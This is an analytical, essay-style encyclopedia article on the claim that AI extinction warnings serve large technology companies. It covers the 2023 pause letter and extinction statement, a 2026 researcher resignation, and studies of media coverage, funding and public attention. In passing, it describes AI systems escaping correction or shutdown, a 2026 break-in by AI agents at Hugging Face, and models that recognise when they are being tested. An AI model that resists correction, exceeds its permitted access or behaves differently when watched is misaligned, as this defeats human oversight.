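# The argument that AI extinction warnings serve large technology companies

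## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument that AI extinction warnings serve large technology companies is a criticism of the extinction narrative, meaning public talk that presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction, whoever voices it and whether or not it is true. The argument's best-known proponents are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. They say this narrative helps the companies that build AI by drawing attention away from damage those companies already do, making their products look more powerful than they are, shifting blame from the companies to the machines, and making the companies seem indispensable to anyone who wants to regulate them.

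The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023, around two public warnings about AI. It came back in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted a warning that drew more than a hundred million views.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Most people on either side of the dispute belong to one of two communities. One is AI ethics, whose researchers and activists study present harms and the power of the firms behind AI. Present harms are the damage that AI systems and their makers already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited data labour, faulty automated decisions and military use. A good example is the 2018 study of facial recognition software by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, which Fortune (2022) called a landmark. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face, and found that the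 programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time.

AI safety is the research and advocacy community mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The usual worry is roughly that developers will train a system that is better than people at planning, science and persuasion, but whose goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. Because the system would be more capable than its developers, they would be unable to correct it or switch it off. Nobody can test this scenario in advance, so people in AI safety argue from theory, tests on existing models and incidents that look like early, small versions of the problem.

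The critics also use the idea of regulatory capture, a term from political economy for a situation in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they exist to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on an industry for their information, and perhaps for their next job, drift towards its view of what is reasonable. Expensive rules can also benefit a big company, because small rivals cannot afford to comply. In the textbook American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline for the main interstate routes between 1938 and 1978. In AI, the firms with most to gain from capture would be the incumbents, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta that already lead in building large models.

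### From a Google paper to the extinction statement

In late 2020 Bender, Gebru and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A "stochastic parrot" is a machine that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender and her co-authors warned about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that models absorb from web text, and readers who mistake fluent output for understanding, but they did not include human extinction among the dangers. They asked developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before training a model, to select and document its training data carefully, and to put effort into research other than building ever larger models.

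Google's managers wanted the paper withdrawn. Gebru told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had ordered her to retract it at a meeting the week before Thanksgiving. Gebru replied with a six-page document answering whatever objections she could gather. Kacholia then asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the names off it. Gebru's employment ended on 2 December 2020. Google said that she had resigned, and Gebru said that Google had fired her. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, partly sided with her, writing that the company "forced her out". Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against the dismissal. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper, and accused her of moving confidential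 files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March 2021. Two of its four listed authors, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, were at the University of Washington, though some later reports, including *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, give the impression that Google pushed out all four.

This history explains much of the later distrust. Google's managers would not let researchers publish a paper on energy use and bias in existing models. Two and a half years later, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a public warning about extinction. This is only one case, and Google disputed Gebru's account, but anyone who had lived through it would probably wonder why the company tolerated one kind of criticism so much more easily than the other.

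In March 2023 the paper turned up unexpectedly in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed it. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press took it up a week later, after someone had shared the embargoed text early. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, though they did not mention extinction outright. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced their demands. They wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.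 Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cites *Stochastic Parrots* in a footnote to that claim. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Gebru wrote, as quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing a paper implies that it supports that one sentence, not the whole letter. His reply doesn't fully address the complaint, because the sentence itself assumes that machines can have human-competitive intelligence, which Bender and Gebru dispute.

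On 31 March 2023 Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a joint reply to the pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with one of the letter's proposals, for provenance and watermarking systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals and steered the discussion towards imagined digital minds. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes at length the dangers they wanted discussed, which were the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic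 Parrots* called for regulation aimed at transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They also argued that companies had chosen to race towards larger models for profit, so the public was entitled to ask what companies should build at all, and not only whether they should slow down.

The sides in this exchange were not clearly divided. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, criticised it too, but she argued that AI can worsen existential dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that not every signatory agreed with the whole text.

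In March 2023, Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set out "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). According to Fortune (2023), Bender thought it fed the hype around AI even as it claimed to point out the dangers. In these remarks, neither critic named the leading laboratories as the intended beneficiaries. That would have been hard to argue, since the letter asked them to stop work for half a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not sign it and complained that it lacked technical nuance.

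Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that the industry's leaders did sign. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. The statement included no call for a pause, a law or any change in anyone's conduct. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming out" for people who had so far voiced such fears only in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Bender compared it to an episode of *Scooby-Doo*. She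 said the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, and that the right response was to pull off the mask.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter that would have halted their work, but both signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them. Critics can reasonably find this suggestive, but the signatures are also consistent with another explanation. Hundreds of people will agree on one sentence far more easily than on a programme, and Hendrycks's center kept the text short for that reason.

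### The four claims

Gebru, Bender and Whittaker seldom list the parts of their case separately and often combine them in a single sentence. Their case contains four causal claims, each describing a different way the extinction narrative benefits technology companies.

- The distraction claim: the narrative takes attention, money or legislative effort from present harms. Companies then face fewer rules, lawsuits and awkward questions about what they are doing now.
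- The hype claim: the narrative inflates the perceived power of AI products, since a machine that might end the world can surely also handle a firm's accounts. Customers buy more readily and investors put a higher value on the company.
- The responsibility claim: describing AI as an agent that escapes control moves blame from the firm to the product. After an accident the public sees a rogue machine, and the company that built and released it can pose as one more worried onlooker.
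- The gatekeeper claim: a danger so large and so technical makes incumbent firms appear to be the only ones able to design and run AI regulation. Lawmakers defer to them, and the resulting rules suit them better than they suit anyone else.

Whittaker has put the distraction claim most forcefully. In the 2023 interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she listed people whom AI systems already hurt: low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people, and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world treats everyone else's injuries as if they did not matter until then. This is partly a moral point, which would stand even if no company profited. The causal part of the claim needs evidence that attention to extinction reduces attention to the people she listed.

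The responsibility claim predates both 2023 documents. In 2022, Gebru complained to The Markup about journalists who wrote of language models as "some magical intelligent being rather than an artifact created by humans". The 2023 reply to the pause letter made the same point when it said that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". For the gatekeeper claim, critics most often cite Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, in which he asked for the licensing of powerful models.

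Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and they sometimes conflict. If extinction talk keeps legislators from acting, as in one version of the distraction claim, it cannot also be giving incumbent firms a set of rules to control. Both could happen in different countries or different years, but a critic who counts every failed bill as distraction and every successful one as capture has an argument that no outcome could disprove. The hype claim has a similar weakness, because fear can drive customers away as well as impress them.

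The claims also differ in how much they depend on extinction being unlikely. The hype claim depends on it a good deal, because describing a product's power accurately doesn't inflate it. The distraction claim depends on it in part, because "distraction" implies that what people look at matters less than what they overlook. The responsibility and gatekeeper claims hardly depend on it, because a company could be on course to build something lethal while blaming the machine for accidents along the way and writing its own rules. Someone who takes extinction seriously would therefore have more reason than Bender to worry about the gatekeeper claim.

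### Intent and effect

Each of the claims has two versions. The intent version is that firms spread the extinction narrative in order to benefit from it, and the effect version is that they benefit whatever anyone intended. Bender's *Scooby-Doo* remark fits the intent version, because she says the shouting is meant "to distract everyone". Mitchell's remark about the pause letter fits the effect version, because she said whom the narrative benefits but left open whether its authors had planned that.

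Critics and defenders often switch between the two readings, which matters because each needs a different kind of evidence. The intent reading is about what people meant to do. Internal emails could support it, as would evidence that executives who warn of extinction on stage laugh about it in private, and it could be true even of a campaign that failed. To test the effect reading, a researcher has to compare what happens to public attention, share prices, lawsuits or laws when extinction is in the news with what would have happened otherwise. A survey experiment can do some of that. Whether the speakers are sincere doesn't affect whether the effect reading is true.

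The most common defence of the warnings is that many of the people who issue them held the same fears long before they had a product to sell, and that some have given up money or jobs to voice them. These are good reasons to doubt that the warnings are intended to serve large technology companies, but not to doubt that they have that effect. Equally, even if an alarming headline raised a company's valuation, that would not show that anyone wrote the headline for that purpose. Neither the intent nor the effect bears on whether the danger is real, since a warning can be sincere, profitable and correct.

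### The return of the argument in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. In seven posts he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", anticipating the reply he would get.

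Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon the next day. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger called Coxon correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is his own judgement and is not based on any measurement. Coxon had written of the end of the decade, and the summary of *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a detailed blog account of the affair, gives Hubinger's period as "this decade" too, which would cut it by more than half.

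Accounts of Coxon's length of service became even more confused because people used it to decide whether to believe him. The political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise at so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job", in a post that Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. According to another account, Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two months. Coxon himself told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested. His figures are at least consistent with each other, since employees have to stay six months for their shares to vest. The "three years" in his first post covers his time at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

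Coxon's shares matter to the claim that extinction warnings are intended as promotion. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and giving up unvested equity would be an odd thing to do if he were trying to promote his employer. This defence is slightly weakened by the equity he still owned in OpenAI, which would also rise in value if extinction talk benefits AI companies in general, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with human lives. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The timing shows that Coxon wanted to be heard, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic wanted him to be.

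The effect reading held up better over the week. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that extinction was back in the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, but granted that many of their founders had held such fears for years. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing the development of frontier AI, in which he made clear that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. Paddo, who is not a member of the AI ethics community, thought this looked like a way for Amodei to accept the diagnosis and keep control. That is close to the gatekeeper claim, and it requires no bad faith on Amodei's part. Coxon had described the same logic from the inside when he wrote that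 people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must get there first.

Coxon relied partly on private conversations, but he also cited the summer's security incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and models that recognise when someone is testing them. In 2023 critics could answer most extinction warnings by saying that nobody had seen anything like what they described. By September 2026 this was harder to argue, and critics focused more on who gains from the warnings.

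The argument had considerable standing by then. *WIRED* published an interview with Gebru on 11 September, three days after Coxon's thread. On 30 September the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named her one of its four laureates for 2026, chosen from 200 nominations. The citation, quoted in ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026), honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and human agency, but does not mention extinction.

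## How extinction talk is said to draw attention from present harms, and what the evidence shows

The claim that extinction talk draws attention and resources away from present harms is probably the best-known part of the argument. Critics made it many times in 2023 and again in September 2026, but they differed on which harms were being neglected and whose attention was being diverted.

### The harms critics want people to look at

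Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to warn that AI could soon surpass people in intelligence and learn to destroy humanity. On CNN he said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She found it "stunning" that anyone would say this about harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took him to mean "Those aren't existential to me", and imagined him reasoning that he had millions of dollars and stakes in many AI startups. She made the objection less personally in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, where she said that focusing on extinction means making everyone wait until the most privileged people are in danger too, which she called another way of "sitting on our hands while these harms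 play out".

This seems too quick a reply to people who fear extinction. A disaster that killed everyone would kill low-wage workers too, and someone can fear it without thinking that a wrongful arrest is trivial. But Hinton's remark did rank the two kinds of harm, and Whittaker has a stronger case about whose warnings the public hears. Gebru and Mitchell had left Google unwillingly two years earlier, and Whittaker says she saw no support from Hinton for them or for her own organising. When he left, reporters gave him what she called a "redemption tour". His scientific fame explains much of that attention, though her complaint is partly about fame.

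Whittaker also thinks extinction talk distracts people from the few corporations that control the technology and decide whom it serves. While at Google, she organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. So she thinks people overlook military use and corporate power as well as injuries to particular groups.

In August 2023 Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, gave a longer list in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They added the badly paid and often traumatic work of labelling data to keep a model's worst output from users, and described employers who lay people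 off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. In their account, extinction talk mainly distracts regulators. Corporate laboratories publish what Hanna and Bender regard as junk science, "AI doomers" cite it, and officials settle for voluntary promises like those AI executives made to President Biden that summer.

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* complained that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and gets in the way of regulating the harms AI is causing now. In their headline, they urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that it was absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. Both men have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They pointed out that the two kinds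 of danger can be connected, because every other threat becomes harder to deal with if algorithms that addict people to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis.

Price and Connelly also doubted that the editors had the expertise to dismiss the danger. They argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in freezing weather. If they are right about AI, drawing some attention away from present harms might be justified, but whether this has happened is a separate question.

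Some people inside the industry also argued that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thought it absurd to spend the public's time debating extinction. These statements count against the view that extinction talk shields AI companies in general, because at least two companies had senior people who wanted less of it.

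In September 2026, Lennard (2026) repeated the complaint about partly different harms in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The article appeared in The Intercept after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown in AI development. Her main concerns were data centres and military AI. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, which is the effect reading of the claim. She also called the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Coxon had resigned the week before, and Amodei, at least, was openly responding to him.

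The technology writer Karl Bode blamed the press more than the executives. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he argued that the coverage hid a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. He named companies that use automation to make health care harder to get and to undermine organised labour and creative workers, and he noted that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the coverage. Bode accepted some frightening possibilities, including AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on power grids, but rejected the idea that software will become aware and kill everyone. However, Hubinger's post about the chance of extinction concerned the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, and the usual argument for extinction risk does not require a conscious machine.

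Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes an argument that only partly supports the distraction claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and agreed that people at the leading laboratories believe what they say. He wrote that AI is already causing harms and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. But the damage he emphasizes is the wealth and power that OpenAI and Anthropic have gained, which he attributes to frightening talk attracting investors, a different mechanism from distraction.

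### Four things that extinction talk could displace

When these writers say that extinction talk misdirects attention, they may mean what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what funders pay researchers to study, or what lawmakers spend their time on. Joy Buolamwini named the last two in October 2023, when she warned that putting hypothetical harms first would redirect resources and legislative attention. Any of the four can change without the others changing. People don't have a fixed amount of worry, and someone who becomes anxious about extinction may become more anxious about facial recognition too. A foundation with an annual budget, or a committee with six hearing dates left before an election, has much less room to address both.

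The effect of extinction coverage on coverage of present harms depends partly on whether total coverage is fixed. Suppose a country's newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction, and extinction coverage then rises to 60 articles. If editors have room for only 100, coverage of present harms falls by half, to 40 articles. If they instead give AI more space, they might publish 160 articles, 100 of them about present harms. The share about present harms would then have fallen from 80 percent to 62.5 percent, even though the number had risen by 20. A critic and a defender of extinction warnings could disagree about whether this second case shows displacement if the critic compares shares and the defender compares amounts.

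Even the article counts can mislead. Coverage of present harms might have been growing anyway, because more people were using AI, and might have reached 120 articles without the resignation. The resignation would then have reduced coverage by 20 articles, even though the count rose. To show displacement, a researcher has to estimate that 120, which is the hardest number in the example to get.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, raises a similar problem about cause and effect. Excitement about AI, investment in it and fear of extinction all grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fear may have been a result of the boom rather than a cause of it. The paper concedes that extinction talk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Hinton's comparison of his own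 concerns with Gebru's meets at least the last condition. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 does not, because it omits present harms without belittling them.

### The Zurich experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested whether extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and let nobody take part twice.

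The main design was the same each time. One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

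In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question, which they call "capability", mixed up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

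The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look convincing by chance, so the table gives stricter, adjusted P values.

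| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
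| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it. They did not reliably become less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms too. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That rating is strange if they took "existential" literally, which suggests that the question measured perceived impact only crudely.

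The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment is what the distraction claim predicts, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment. The coefficient and unadjusted P value that Hoes and Gilardi report for the third imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, and the third included no Britons. Hoes and Gilardi write in their results section that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes these numbers better than the flat denial in their title and discussion.

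Hoes does not seem to have been biased in favor of AI safety, since she called extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomes her result, calls the phrase obnoxious but points out that any bias she had would have worked against that result.

The evidence is limited because participants answered after a single short exposure to five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about months or years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between concerns when giving ratings, so they could rate bias, job losses and extinction all highly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank problems or sign a petition, but they tested for distraction using the ratings.

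A more serious limit is that the experiments survey individuals, who don't set institutional priorities. A legislature could drop a bill on facial recognition to make time for a hearing on superintelligence, an editor could reassign an investigative reporter, or a foundation could close a programme, all while the public stayed just as worried about present harms such as wrongful arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating language models like people, likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes is also careful in her own summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"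 come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. They provide little evidence about Hanna and Bender's version of the claim, which is about regulators.

### What journalists covered

News coverage of AI's dangers suggests that extinction has not crowded out other risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some negative impact of AI. An article could belong to several categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, while just over half covered what the paper calls societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related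 risks, including privacy and discrimination.

Environmental harm received much less coverage, at 1.86 percent. Someone who cares mainly about the water and electricity that data centres use could fairly complain that journalists wrote about extinction almost four times as often. But Allaham and his colleagues did not measure whether one subject had displaced the other. Their figures also pool nearly three years, which could hide a burst of extinction coverage in the spring of 2023. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and a language model did the sorting. When the researchers compared its work with their own on 1,060 items, they judged about 15 percent of its labels plainly wrong.

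A second paper by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at American outlets. It found that when outlets on the right wrote about the safety and failures of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while outlets on the left wrote more about weak guardrails and unreliable models. But outlets on the right also devoted a larger share of their articles to discrimination and toxic content, 36.1 percent against 24.9 percent on the left. If extinction coverage simply displaced coverage of present harms, their share should have been smaller.

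But right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often focused on different kinds of discrimination. Those on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while those on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. An outlet's politics may well determine which harms its readers hear about, whether or not it also covers extinction risk.

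*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, also gives little support to the idea that speculation dominates serious newspapers. The papers' journalists focused more on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people they quoted about a tool were its makers or sellers.

Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, reports that fear of an AI apocalypse was the top story on American network television one evening in mid-September 2026. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias, and suspects the networks of campaigning for regulatory capture, but it is easy to check which story led the bulletins. An evening bulletin has only one lead story, so extinction must have displaced another. The displaced story may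 not have been about AI, though. On most evenings it would probably have been about a war, an election or the weather, and a story about data labellers in Nairobi would not have led the news anyway.

### Money and lawmakers' time

The experiments and the studies of news coverage do not cover policymaking or grant funding, the two areas where resources are most limited. Late in 2023 an AI governance researcher gathered the available evidence, using five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. The researcher works closer to AI safety than to AI ethics and so has an obvious stake in the answer, but disclosed this, called every piece of evidence weak on its own, and counted one piece against their own side.

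The searches covered fourteen topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, Gebru, Bender, Whittaker and organisations such as the AI Now Institute. Interest in most of them was higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before. The researcher then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general interest in AI. For ten of the topics, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to raise searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, and to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These estimates hold only if no other event affected both searches about extinction and searches on these topics, which is hard to believe for 2023, when ChatGPT was new and authors were starting to sue AI companies over copyright.

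Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also had sudden jumps in Twitter followers during or just after the period when extinction was most in the news. These jumps may be weak evidence of interest in present harms. Journalists who covered the warnings needed someone to disagree with them, and Bender and Whittaker did so memorably. Thousands of people may have learned that Bender thinks extinction talk is nonsense without learning anything about present harms such as wage theft.

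Grants are better evidence than public curiosity, because money spent on one issue can't also be spent on another. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from roughly $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how many years. But Ford was already committed to this field, and foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in attitudes that spring might not have affected their grants by August. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that funding for AI ethics disappeared right away.

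People who worry about extinction have also raised large sums. Marcus guesses that they have received close to a billion dollars, if not more. Even if that is right, the size of the sum doesn't show that AI ethics lost anything. If a donor gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction but would otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, research on biased algorithms loses nothing. It does lose if a university department uses its one vacant post for AI safety instead of AI ethics. Telling how common each case is would require knowing what the donors and departments would have done otherwise.

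Policymakers in Washington seem to have paid attention to present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and transparency, among other subjects. Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, so hearings and votes would be a better measure. President Trump later rescinded the order, which Allaham and colleagues mention as a sign of how political the subject has become. The rescission removed federal protections against present harms, but extinction talk played no part in it, so it fits Bode's complaint about deregulation better than the distraction claim.

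The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the critics' best example, and the one that the governance researcher counted as evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation, which is reasonable if those processes were getting enough of ministers' time. Jess Whittlestone was not sure that Britain had the balance right. She told TIME that extreme risks were getting so much more attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far", a worry that carries some weight because she has mostly worked on extreme risks from AI herself.

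According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers concentrated on safety at the international conferences of 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings welcomes the change for now because resources are limited and more urgent risks need most of them. This reasoning accepts the critics' premise that governments have to choose between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms. But the change would prove the critics right only if ministers spent the time they saved in Paris on discrimination, surveillance and labour, and they could just as easily have spent it on attracting investment.

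The last indicator, environmentalism, was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people do complain about the attention that climate change gets instead. But rich countries had mostly brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change, so they never had to choose between the two in the way that AI's critics fear.

### The attorneys general suits of October 2026

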